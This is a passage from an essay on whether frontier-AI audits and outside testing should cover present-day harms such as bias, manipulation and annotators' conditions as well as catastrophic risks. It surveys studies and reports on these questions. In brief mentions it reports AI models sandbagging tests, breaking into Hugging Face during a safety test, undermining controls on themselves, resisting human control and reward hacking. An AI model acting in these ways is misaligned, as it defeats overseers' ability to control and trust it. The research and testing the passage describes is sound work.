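This argument succeeds only if a law covers the harm and leads someone to look for it. New York's audit law is one test of the second condition. Coverage is easiest to show for hiring and lending. It is harder to show for a chatbot that gives a voter a wrong answer or praises a foolish plan, since neither is discrimination and often nobody has been sold anything under false pretences. Annotators may work for a contractor in another country, under that country's labour law, and the developer may not disclose who they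 are.

A subject left out of a document about frontier models may not be getting attention elsewhere. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after his veto, leaves out the effects of AI on labour and many kinds of misuse. It describes these as opportunities for further work with other experts, and does not claim that existing agencies are dealing with them. It also suggests reviewing regulators' existing powers to find out where new ones are needed. People who argue that existing laws are better placed to address these harms tend to skip that step.

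### Damage that nobody can undo

Bommasani and colleagues accept that experts disagree about how likely the worst outcomes are, but warn that powerful AI could cause harms that are "potentially irreversible". Older industries usually learn from accidents, but that method does not protect against such harms.

Suppose a biased screening tool wrongly rejects 50 people a month and a regulator takes six months to discover it. Testing the tool before release would have spared 300 people. That is a real harm, but discovering the fault earlier would have reduced it, and each month of use supplied more evidence. A model that helps someone start an epidemic may give no such warning after its release, and discovering the problem afterwards doesn't undo the harm.

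The contrast is sharper when a developer publishes a model's weights, because it can't recall downloaded copies the way it can withdraw or retrain a model that runs on its own computers. Those copies still contain the model's biases and its information about pathogens. Employers have a reason to stop using an old copy once they learn it is biased, but finding out that a copy is dangerous gives an attacker a reason to keep it.

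Irreversibility alone can't justify the narrow focus. Correcting the screening tool doesn't give 300 people the jobs they missed, and nobody can undo a single death that follows a chatbot's bad advice. A developer can correct the cause of a harm but often can't undo the harm itself. To distinguish a pandemic from a single death, a defender also has to appeal to scale, as OpenAI does. Its 2025 framework counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The argument from irreversibility will be much less persuasive to anyone who rejects that emphasis on scale, such as the critics who want more attention to individual risk.

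The argument has also favoured testing just before release, which may be too late to prevent loss of control. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, warned that a powerful model with the wrong goals could cause a disaster while its developer was still training it or using it internally. During a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, concluded that release was "no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. If Hobbhahn is right, some outside evaluators need to work during training, before the public has access to the model.

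### What invited testers can do that the public can't

Anyone with an ordinary account can ask ChatGPT to assess two job applications that differ only in the applicant's name. Testing whether a model can help with weapons is harder to do from outside, because a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked that time. OpenAI therefore gave its outside biology and cybersecurity testers a version of GPT-5 without those safeguards, as it later did for METR with GPT-5.6. Several other groups could read GPT-5's reasoning for signs that it was deliberately doing badly on a test.

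Some subjects require even more access. OpenAI says that nobody outside a classified setting can fully study how a model might help build a nuclear weapon, and it moved nuclear risk into a category for further research partly for that reason.

Economists would call this comparative advantage. Suppose that in a month an invited team can run either one weapons test or four bias tests, while a university group with ordinary accounts can run three bias tests and no weapons tests. If the invited team spends the month on bias, it runs four bias tests, three of which a second university group could have run, and nobody runs a weapons test. It therefore makes sense for the invited team to stay with weapons tests, even though it is better at both kinds.

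Uninvited testers may also be better placed to judge bias and report it frankly, because they don't depend on the developer for continued access. The draft of the California report, as quoted by the California committee, lists three strengths of third-party testing: thousands of people are willing to do it, they come from more varied backgrounds than a developer's staff, and they have no contract with the company. An invited team is small and bound by a confidentiality agreement. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side" because companies give access voluntarily.

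Barnett and Thiergart show that a test for weapons misuse is reassuring only if the testers are better than attackers at getting dangerous help out of the model. Testers can gain that advantage through access to a version without safeguards or permission to retrain the model. If the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them, attackers have nearly everything the testers had. Comparative advantage is therefore a much weaker reason to reserve weapons tests for an invited few when a model's weights are public, although the tests still need expertise and secrecy.

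For present-day harms, this reply holds only if testers can learn enough from an ordinary account. That may be true for many tests of bias, but an ordinary account doesn't let them see how millions of other people's conversations went, which instructions a company gave its annotators, or what a child said to a chatbot over several months. Uninvited testers also need to work without fear of being sued or having their accounts closed, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend legal protection for them.

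This is in some tension with the argument from context. If a tester with full access can learn little about hiring bias because the hospital's cut-off matters so much, a student with an ordinary account can't learn more. The two arguments are compatible only if outsiders with accounts study the chatbot the public uses, while vendors, employers and regulators study the hiring software. That division of labour depends on all of those groups doing the work assigned to them.

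### Days instead of weeks

Invited testers are already short of time. Some told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting days to study a model before release, where they used to get weeks. Several teams often share a single rate-limited connection to the model and reach the limit before they finish. Some large tests now need so much computing power that they are too expensive to run.

Good test questions are expensive too. One company asked EquiStamp, which evaluates models for others, for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test that would require a model to find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy knowledge of such flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. EquiStamp's chief executive, Chris Canal, says the Russian and North Korean governments bid up the prices.

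Cutting a test short can make a model look less capable than it is. Barnett and Thiergart describe a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of the software flaws of a certain kind. When other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better procedure, it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and all of them when allowed several. A team with too little time might have stopped at 5% and called the model harmless. If each new topic takes days away from the existing ones, more of the published results will be misleading in this way.

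This is probably the strongest practical reason for keeping the list short, but it applies only when a new topic uses the same resources. Bias questions would count against the shared limit before release, but they need few scarce experts, as AISI's career-advice test suggests, and testers could ask many of the questions after release. The shortage is also partly the developers' choice. Chan thinks that short deadlines and limited access both result from testing being voluntary. A company could open a second connection for a second team, and adding a topic would then take much less away from the first team.

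Access has improved for some testers since July. In November 2026 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working there for four months. The team will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, both during and after training. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the arrangement appears much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman had promised. It still gives testers much more access than a few days on a shared connection.

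Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the six companies that signed the White House accord have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. If these auditors have their own staff and access, they could examine further topics without taking time from METR or Apollo.

One of the November projects already comes close to examining a present-day harm. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests, including how well they detect manipulation.

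## The proposal to widen frontier audits to harms to users

Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's tests for manipulation because OpenAI agreed to the project. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) argues that outside auditors should routinely examine some harms to users, alongside weapons and cyberattack risks. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce are among its co-authors. Those organisations would probably gain work from the proposal, though a co-author need not endorse every claim.

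In this kind of audit, independent experts check whether a developer's claims about safety and security are true, and they compare its systems and practices with the relevant standards. Both tasks require confidential information, such as test logs, records of decisions and interviews with staff.

### Which harms qualify

The auditors would focus on harms directly traceable to what a company did or failed to do. Brundage and colleagues sort these harms into four categories. The least familiar, "emergent social phenomena", covers harms that arise as people and AI systems interact, without an attacker or an obvious malfunction. The table gives examples of each category and the proposal's assessment of how far existing policies and rules cover it.

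| Category | Examples | Company policies | California and New York laws | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional misuse | Cyberattacks, weapons, fraud, large-scale disinformation | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Unintended system behaviour | A system resists human control or permanently deletes critical files | Partly | Partly | Fully |
| Information security | Theft of model weights or users' data | Fully | Fully | Fully |
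| Emergent social phenomena | Addiction to AI, emotional dependence, psychosis, help with self-harm | Partly | Not at all | Partly |

The entries for company policies group developers such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon together, so a subject could be marked "partly" even if most of them ignore it. In METR's comparison of twelve safety frameworks, only two named manipulation.

The gaps in the last row would make an auditor's job harder. An auditor who examines information security can hold a company to its own policy and to the law. For emotional dependence, the California and New York laws set no standard, and the company's policy may not mention the subject. Brundage and colleagues recognise that checking a company's claims achieves little when the claims are trivial, so they want auditors to apply informal best practices too. They also concede that nobody has yet agreed on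 detailed criteria for frontier audits. The first auditors to examine emotional dependence would have to decide how much dependence is too much, which is the kind of decision Starr did not want experts to make.

To see whether the categories left anything out, Brundage and colleagues compared them with the 300 most recent entries in the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI. The categories covered every incident except those that involved no frontier system, such as those with Waymo's self-driving cars, and those that caused no very significant harm, such as a machine-learning book that contained invented citations.

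The comparison is some evidence that the categories are broad enough to cover the incidents people report. But the proposal gives no count for either exception, and an incident database is a poor way to find bias. A journalist can report a death that follows a chatbot's advice, but a slight bias in a hiring model may produce no such event, and the applicants it affects may never know about it.

### Bias, workers and slow changes to society

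Discrimination is not among the examples that define the four categories. The proposal's glossary lists "biased outputs" as one form of unintended system behaviour, but includes only behaviour serious enough to risk large-scale harm. It also mentions system bias as a possible cause of accidents. An auditor could therefore examine bias, but only if it was serious enough to risk harm on that scale.

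How severe a harm appears depends on whether auditors count it for each customer or across all customers, and the definition doesn't specify which. Suppose a model lowers women's chances of an interview by 3 percentage points, and each hospital that uses it receives applications from 600 women a year. One hospital would wrongly turn away 18 women a year. A hundred such hospitals would turn away 1,800, which looks much more like large-scale harm. If auditors looked at one customer at a time, they might never find enough harm to reach the threshold.

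Even read generously, the proposal would leave much of the hiring problem for others to address. The audits would cover companies that develop frontier models, but not those that only build products on them. Brundage and colleagues want separate assessments for particular sectors and high-risk uses. Their plan is also designed mainly for developers that keep their weights private.

The omission of harm to workers is stranger, because a developer's decisions can directly harm its annotators, which seems to satisfy the proposal's own rule. All four categories cover a system's use, behaviour or security, and none covers harm to people while they help to make it. The list is meant as a minimum, and Brundage and colleagues say that someone could accept the rest of their plan but change its scope. Adding annotators' conditions might require little extra access, since auditors at the higher levels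 would already interview staff and inspect training data.

The proposal deliberately leaves out what it calls structural risks, such as the transformation of the economy, the gradual loss of skills as people rely on AI for analysis, and society's growing vulnerability to power cuts. Brundage and colleagues say they don't oppose auditing such risks, and that requiring companies to disclose more might help address them. The omission follows from their rule. If a generation of accountants forgets how to check a balance sheet, no single company's decision will have caused it, whereas a user's emotional dependence on one chatbot is easier to trace to one company's decisions.

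### What auditors could see inside the company

The proposal describes four levels of audit. At the lowest, auditors spend a few weeks to a few months on one system, testing it through an interface and largely trusting what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that this would cost $300,000 to $600,000, and they recommend this level for every frontier developer. They want the most advanced companies to reach the second level soon, which takes months, costs perhaps $1 million or more, and includes interviews with product staff and information on past incidents. The two highest levels, meant to catch deliberate deception, could cost several million dollars a year and were not yet feasible when the proposal appeared.

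The difference between the two lower levels is large for harms to users. Emotional dependence may take months of conversation to develop, and may be affected by whether the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, so a few weeks of testing one model could easily miss it. An auditor with wider access could read users' complaints and the records of a release decision, and ask the product team what it knew at the time.

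Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to judge the company as a whole, because a sound finding about one part can mislead people about the rest. Audit findings would lapse when the conditions behind them changed, since updating a product can make earlier tests out of date. Each report would state which risks the auditors examined, what they left out and why. That would partly answer the critics' worry that a good result on weapons makes the whole product look safe, but only if readers noticed the exclusions.

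### How small harms might add up to a catastrophe

One philosophical argument for treating the subjects together is that social harm and catastrophe are less separate than they look. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two routes by which AI could cause human extinction or irreversible collapse. The "decisive" route is a single abrupt event, such as a superintelligent system taking control. On the "accumulative" route, many smaller disruptions weaken society until it collapses under a shock it might once have survived. Climate change is similar in that individually minor emissions add up to a major effect.

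Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative route with a story set in 2040. Deepfakes and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and surveillance has worn away trust in institutions. Automation has eliminated almost 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. An AI-driven cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots spread. After years of disinformation, people are too divided to cooperate on a recovery, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

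This is the kind of chain that Loi and colleagues accused longtermists of neglecting. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that the damage would be permanent, since societies recovered from it.

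Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh answers that the complexity is realistic and calls for monitoring systems that warn when damage approaches a critical threshold. She leaves the thresholds, and the simulations that might test the idea, to later research. She describes how a collapse could happen but not how likely it is, which is also true of many stories about a sudden takeover. She sees no inherent reason to find the accumulative route less plausible.

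If Kasirzadeh is right, people who care only about catastrophe have a reason to want outsiders to examine manipulation and false information. But her argument supports a different set of harms from the one in the audit proposal. She does not think every social harm has existential implications. A user losing their savings after a chatbot praises a bad plan would hardly weaken civilisation, whereas mass unemployment might. Brundage and colleagues include harms similar to the user's loss and set economic transformation aside.

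Kasirzadeh also proposes a different kind of institution, a network of bodies that monitor particular sectors and share their findings, much as financial regulators watch for risks to the whole system, with central oversight of advanced AI development. An audit of OpenAI could supply some of the data, but it could not show how OpenAI's products, a rival's products and a government's surveillance system were together affecting public trust.

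### Two research fields that rarely meet

A joint audit would need people who can work on both kinds of harm, but researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom work together. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) presents a network analysis of more than 6,000 papers. It found that connections were mainly within each field and that the links between the two fields were fragile. The paper proposes shared research programmes and venues.

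*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) examined how far papers in each field discuss the other's concerns. It used an AI model to score 3,555 papers, about half from each field, on how seriously they engaged with the other field and how far they combined the two. By these scores, 95.4% of the papers were disengaged. Another 72 placed the two sets of concerns side by side without really connecting them, and 32 attacked the other field. The remaining 59 did what the paper calls critical bridging, which means working on a shared problem without hiding real disagreements.

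The small counts are approximate. When Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 of the papers themselves, their scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's. Agreement rose after they read the model's reasons and changed some of their own scores. Disengagement is also not always a fault, since a paper about a technical bug may have no reason to discuss discrimination. Still, a company looking for auditors who already combine the two subjects would have few to choose from.

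Testing is a promising place to begin. Among the papers that engaged with the other field, about three-quarters from each side dealt with the evidence that a safety claim needs. Researchers in AI ethics complain that many benchmarks never define what they measure. Safety researchers have a similar worry about probes, which are tools for reading a model's internal states. A probe built to detect truthfulness may only be detecting whether a sentence contains the word "not".

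Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also recommend studying how safeguards interfere with one another. Such interference is probably the best technical reason for a joint audit. They cite earlier research in which methods for reducing toxic language biased a model's predictions against marginalised groups. A tester who looked only at toxicity would report an improvement, and one who looked only at bias would find a problem without knowing its cause. An auditor who examined both could tell the developer that the toxicity fix had caused the bias.

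### Scarce experts and a security vocabulary

Supporters of narrow frontier testing can object that a wider audit would spread a small workforce too thinly. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on safety evaluation of frontier AI. They estimate that METR had 21 to 50 staff and Apollo Research 15 to 20. They doubt that existing organisations could immediately meet demand if every developer wanted the most thorough audits, but they think broad coverage at less thorough levels is achievable.

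The proposal would let a lead auditor hire specialists and take responsibility for the whole audit, so a psychologist who studies emotional dependence would not take a virologist's place. Individual audits could cover different subjects, as long as outsiders examined every subject in at least one of them. Auditors could thoroughly review slow-changing matters, such as a company's governance, once or twice a year instead of in the rush before a release. These measures address much of the objection, but they don't create more time for the lead auditor, who would have to understand every specialist's findings. They could also let a company commission the security audit first and put off the one about its users.

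Critics of the narrow focus may fear the opposite, that security specialists will absorb social harms without learning how to study them. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn in general terms of "superficial co-optation", in which people invoke another field's concerns as cover while keeping their own methods and priorities. Their data give this fear some support. Papers that engaged with the other field were more likely than disengaged ones to raise discrimination and similar harms as a risk (42–50% against 35%), but less likely to work on techniques for making systems fairer (18–25% against 30%). The samples were small, and these differences were not statistically significant. On auditing, 13 of the 38 bridging papers from AI safety discussed public oversight, compared with one of the 21 from AI ethics.

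The audit proposal's wording raises the same suspicion. Classifying bias as "unintended system behaviour" makes it sound like a malfunction, but a hiring model that favours people who resemble past employees may be doing what the employer wanted. Calling dependence on a chatbot "emergent" suggests that it arises on its own, when a company may have chosen the features that encourage it. This wording is hard to reconcile with a rule about tracing harm to a company's decisions.

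The choice of words would matter less if the right people did the audits. Brundage and colleagues name civil-society experts as possible partners, and they want the board that oversees auditors to include many members from outside the AI and auditing industries. But the specialist qualifications they suggest for auditors are in subjects such as alignment, cybersecurity and biosecurity, and none cover psychology, discrimination or working conditions. Without those subjects, a security specialist could end up judging whether a chatbot is bad for a lonely teenager. Adding them would be a small amendment to the plan.

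## How large the gap is and whether the focus on catastrophe causes it

The case for adding bias or working conditions to frontier audits is stronger if nobody else examines them. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) made the largest count of who examines such topics in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, published in the 2026 proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning. Between July and October 2025, they collected the reports developers released with 186 models. They then searched for later evaluations and found 248 sources, including academic papers and public leaderboards. They also interviewed ten people who build or evaluate models.

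### Seven subjects and a scale for detail

Reuel and colleagues looked for seven subjects. Two concern bias: stereotyped or degrading portrayals of a group, and worse performance for some groups, such as speakers of a less common language. A third, "sensitive content", covers hate speech, violence and material that offends in a particular culture. The others are privacy, environmental impact, financial costs, and the labour of people who prepare training data and moderate content. The list does not include manipulation or false information, so the study covers only two of the four harms at the centre of this dispute.

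Annotators gave each report a score from 0 to 3 on each subject. On bias, for example, a report scores 0 if it has no evaluation, 1 if it only mentions checking for bias, 2 if it gives a percentage on a named benchmark, and 3 if it gives a result with enough detail for readers to understand the test. Two annotators separately scored 390 items and agreed exactly on 85% of them, so the scores are fairly consistent.

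The scale measures how much detail a report gives, not how good the test was, so a well-described test of the wrong thing scores 3 and a developer that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing scores 0.

| Subject | Release reports with no evaluation, of 186 | Ratings of outside evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes and degrading portrayals | 125 | 465 |
| Worse performance for some groups | 121 | 386 |
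| Sensitive content | 93 | 1,388 |
| Privacy | 154 | 162 |
| Environmental costs | 109 | 154 |
| Financial costs | 100 | 164 |
| Data and moderation labour | 171 | 0 |

Each outside rating is one source's score for one model on one subject, so a leaderboard that ranks dozens of models can add dozens of ratings. The column is therefore a better guide to which subjects outsiders evaluate than to how many outsiders there are. About half of the 2,719 ratings concern sensitive content.

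None concerns labour. Developers don't fill that gap, since only 15 of their 186 release reports (8%) mention the subject at all.

### Why 0.77 and 2.64 are hard to compare

Overall, developers' own evaluations average 0.77 for detail, and outsiders' evaluations average 2.64. Much of the difference comes from how Reuel and colleagues found the two groups of evaluations.

For developers, the researchers started from a list of models and scored every release report on all seven subjects, whether or not it contained an evaluation. This produced 1,302 scores, 873 of them zeros. For outsiders, they searched for evaluations of subjects such as bias, toxicity and privacy, so a university group that had never evaluated carbon emissions received no score on that subject instead of a zero. They also limited their search for papers to peer-reviewed work, and peer reviewers tend to require the description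 of methods that earns a 3.

The comparison is fairer without the zeros, which are cases where a developer released a model without reporting any evaluation of the subject. The release reports then average about 1.7. Outsiders still describe their tests better, but the gap is about half as large. The number of zeros is more worrying, because they make up two out of three cases.

The study's regression controls for the developer, its country, the year and whether the model's weights are public, and still shows that developers give far less detail on every subject except labour. But it uses the same zeros, so it can't correct for how the sources entered the study.

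The figure of 0.77 is also easy to misread because it matches the average for release reports on models built by academics, which might look like a copying error. Release reports average 0.56, both for industry and for all developers together. The overall average could still be 0.77 if it includes roughly 200 ratings of evaluations that developers published after release, which tended to be fuller. Some of these came very late. OpenAI released GPT-3.5 without a report, and the model's fairness results appeared a year and a half later, when many people had already chosen to use it.

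### A decline in bias reporting, and a late recovery

Reuel and colleagues conclude that developers now report less about bias and environmental impact than they used to. Their paper gives average scores for each quarter. The table combines these into yearly averages, weighting each quarter by its number of models.

| Subject | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | January–September 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stereotypes and degrading portrayals | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
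| Sensitive content | 1.12 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| Environmental costs | 1.71 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.23 |
| Data and moderation labour | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Bias reporting fell, mostly between 2023 and 2024. But the average for bias rose from 0.32 in April to June 2025 to 1.09 in July to September, the last quarter in the study. That was the highest average since early 2023. The last quarter included only 11 models, so the recovery may not mean much, but the data don't show a steady decline.

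Field-wide averages can also change when no company changes its habits. If many small developers release models in the same quarter, and small developers seldom report on bias, the average falls. Following individual companies avoids this problem. Meta reported on bias in detail for its OPT model and the first two versions of Llama, but mentioned it only vaguely for its most recent release in the study. Google and Anthropic show similar trends. These company trends are the best evidence that the decline is real, at least among some large developers.

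### Plenty of outside testing, little of it by invitation

The detail most relevant to the dispute is that Reuel and colleagues looked at reports that outsiders such as AISI, METR and Apollo Research had produced in cooperation with developers, but left them out of the study. Their account of the study's methods gives the reason, which is that the evaluations dealt with matters such as biosecurity, outside the study's seven subjects.

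Outsiders often examine social harms, but developers seldom invite them to. This finding is more convincing because the researchers were not trying to prove anything about invitations. However, an invited test of bias would not have appeared in the data if its results stayed confidential. The finding also provides little evidence about manipulation, which is not among the seven subjects.

An invitation matters more for some harms than for others. Outside evaluators have tested for hate speech without one, but they produced no ratings on labour, where an ordinary user account reveals little.

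Developers invite little outside testing on any subject. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* (2026) maps 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards for frontier models. Developers carried out 68% of them internally, which leaves about 166 for everyone else, or just over two per card. A sociologist who wanted to do this work would be asking to join a very small group. The same outside organisations appear in different developers' cards, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate.

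Most of the money behind these evaluators comes from a few philanthropic, corporate and government sources. If these funders changed their priorities, much of the field might have to follow. This concentration would make it easier for work on catastrophic risk to crowd out work on present-day harms, but it doesn't show that the funders prefer to study catastrophe.

### What people in the industry blame

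In one sense, the focus on catastrophe plainly causes the gap in invited testing, because OpenAI chooses subjects for outside testers largely from its safety framework, and its criteria for that framework exclude bias. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* sets out the stronger claim that critics usually make, which is that work on improbable disasters takes limited talent, money and attention away from people whom AI is already harming.

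Whether the focus on catastrophe causes the gap depends on what would have happened without that focus. If OpenAI had never worried about weapons, it might have invited sociologists to test for discrimination, or it might have invited no outside evaluators at all.

Reuel and colleagues' interviewees gave other reasons for the gaps. One, who works on model design at an American company, said that bias was "not a priority right now" and that the company played it down because of the political climate. This interviewee also said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. An evaluator at a Canadian company said that firms keep quiet about environmental costs to avoid looking bad. Others mentioned staff shortages and a lack of good methods for measuring many of these harms.

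An academic interviewee said that companies test for toxic output because it damages their reputation, but that they see less reputational risk in bias. Release reports cover sensitive content more often than any other subject, which fits this account. The account also weakens the assumption that a company guarding its reputation would test for bias early, because a three-point gap in interview rates, unlike a slur, cannot be shown in a user's screenshot.

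In the answers the study quotes, no interviewee blames work on catastrophic risk for the gaps. This is weak evidence against crowding out. Only five of the ten interviewees worked for companies, and the researchers recruited all ten through their own contacts and those of earlier interviewees. The interviewers showed them charts of the gaps before asking for explanations. The list of questions included time, legal risk, reputation and resources as possible barriers but did not mention catastrophic risk. An interviewee whose colleagues had moved to a biosecurity team could have said so when asked about resources, but would have had to think of it unprompted.

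If the interviewee was referring to the Trump administration, the political explanation doesn't fit most of the decline, which happened in 2024, before that administration took office. The interviews began in September 2025, at the end of the quarter in which bias reporting recovered. Politics may have affected that company without explaining the industry's average.

Environmental reporting fell further than reporting on bias, even though developers had already shown that they could do it. Embarrassment about the figures explains this drop better than competition from weapons testing for staff time, because a developer that knows which chips it used, and for how long, needs very little staff time to publish them.

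### Companies that test most for catastrophe

The study's scores for individual developers suggest that testing for catastrophe does not displace testing for bias, since the companies that do the most of the first mostly report more than average about the second. On stereotypes and degrading portrayals, Google averages 2.0, OpenAI 1.47 and Anthropic 1.22, compared with an industry average of 0.76. Mistral averages 0.27 over 11 releases, and Alibaba zero over 10. xAI is an exception, since it has a safety framework but scores zero.

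Rich companies can afford to test for more things, so the comparison doesn't rule out that OpenAI would have done more on bias if it hadn't run weapons tests. The averages also include models from before any company had a safety framework. Still, if concern about catastrophe were the main reason developers neglect bias, developers who worry less about catastrophe ought to do better on bias than they do.

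The timing gives critics some support. Sixteen companies promised to write safety frameworks in May 2024, and the average score for bias reporting fell from 0.87 in that quarter to 0.23 in the next. A company preparing for new commitments on weapons might well have moved people away from other work. But the later average covers 22 models and doesn't separate companies that had made the promise from those that hadn't. Bias reporting also recovered a year later, when more companies had safety frameworks. Crowding out could explain the fall, but it wouldn't explain the recovery on its own.

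### What companies and universities publish

Research papers also indicate what companies work on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities, and 1,178 dealt with safety or reliability.

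Strauss and colleagues found that company research increasingly concentrates on shaping and testing models before release. Only about 4% of the companies' papers dealt with risks that arise when models are in use, such as persuasion, false information, invented facts, or errors in medicine and finance, compared with 6% of university papers. The difference was larger for bias, and the researchers conclude that only academics now give it attention.

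The difference between 4% and 6% is small, but the universities and companies differ more on some subjects. For every 1,000 papers on generative AI, the universities published about 15 that mentioned misinformation or related terms, and the companies published about 5. The companies published more on factual and coding errors, with about 16 papers compared with the universities' 8. Both published about 4 on ways that models influence behaviour.

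Commercial incentives explain this pattern better than fear of catastrophe does. A lawyer who pays for a chatbot will complain if it invents a court case, but few customers will complain about propaganda that a stranger made with it. Someone worried about human extinction has no obvious reason to study invented court cases more than propaganda.

The counts are small and depend on words in titles and abstracts. The "behavioural" group, for example, includes papers on reward hacking, in which a model finds a way to score well without doing its task. Safety researchers study it partly because they fear losing control of AI. Without those papers, the number on persuasion and sycophancy would probably be even lower. None in the group examined addiction or users' relationships with chatbots.

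Papers are also an imperfect guide to testing. A company can test a product for years without publishing anything, and Strauss and colleagues note that Google DeepMind may be holding back research for competitive reasons. Companies also have a legal motive not to publish, because detailed records of how people use a chatbot could reveal bias or manipulation that a plaintiff could cite in court.

Strauss and colleagues blame the gap on both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, a preoccupation with existential risk. Their evidence for ideology is mostly historical. Research on aligning and evaluating models grew partly out of a philosophy in which the model itself is the source of danger, so researchers study the model in a laboratory more than the product in a school or a hospital. Strauss and colleagues add that some of OpenAI's early papers dealt with models in use, before the company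 turned towards existential risk and profitable products. Both causes would push research away from deployed products, so a count of papers can't show how much each contributed.

They also describe a subtler way for one concern to displace another. Companies increasingly see bias as part of a model's personality, to be adjusted before release, while statisticians usually see it as a measurable difference in how a system treats people. A company could therefore spend as much as ever on "bias" without ever comparing how many men and women its customers' software selects for interview.

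Conference papers give a more reassuring picture of the research field as a whole. *Mind the Gap!* covers 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 45.9% used only terms associated with AI ethics, 44.6% used only terms from AI safety, and 9.5% used both. Safety research has not driven ethics research out of academic conferences, but the total includes some conferences devoted to ethics, and nobody knows how large the ethics share would have been without safety research.

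Work on catastrophic risk can crowd out work on present-day harms only if some researchers could do either. Among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers in the collection, 51% had used terms from both fields. Some of them could probably move between studying bias and studying catastrophic risk. But a virologist who tests models for weapons knowledge is much less likely to have given up a career studying discrimination.

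### Where the money goes

Philanthropists still fund work on present-day concerns. In October 2025, ten American foundations promised $500 million over five years to give people a say in the future of AI, according to the MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*. The fields they support include labour, democracy and education. A promise of this size suggests that warnings of catastrophe have not taken all the money away from these subjects.

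Little of the money seems to be for testing models, however. The MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Grants $18 Million to Advance People-Centered AI* describes the first grants, which support public education about AI, policy research, journalism, community groups and advice for institutions. At the prices Brundage and colleagues estimate, $18 million would pay for 30 to 60 basic frontier audits. The foundations could afford a good deal of testing for bias but have chosen to fund other work first. This may be sensible, since developers can refuse access even to well-funded testers.

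Funding for outside testing in general is unreliable. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* calls philanthropic support unpredictable and insufficient, and proposes that frontier companies pay into a common fund. Evaluators would then depend less on any one developer. But someone would have to decide whether the fund pays for tests of bias. If its managers took their list of dangers from the companies' safety frameworks, the present gap would remain despite the extra money.

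### Whether talk of extinction distracts the public

The claim that focusing on catastrophe distracts from present-day harms is older than the dispute about audits. In a 2023 essay in Scientific American, Alex Hanna and Emily Bender accused AI companies of using dubious research to "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios". This could happen, for example, if people heard so much about extinction that they stopped caring about discrimination, and politicians then felt less pressure to require testing for it.

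Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether warnings of catastrophe draw attention away from present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, most in the United States and the rest in Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introductory text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the *New York Times*, so that they would differ between groups only in subject. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely the outcomes were and how much they would matter.

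The headlines about extinction led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms. In the first experiment, people who read these headlines also rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms. Participants generally considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

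One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of hypotheses. The third and largest experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, so a few such near-misses are to be expected.

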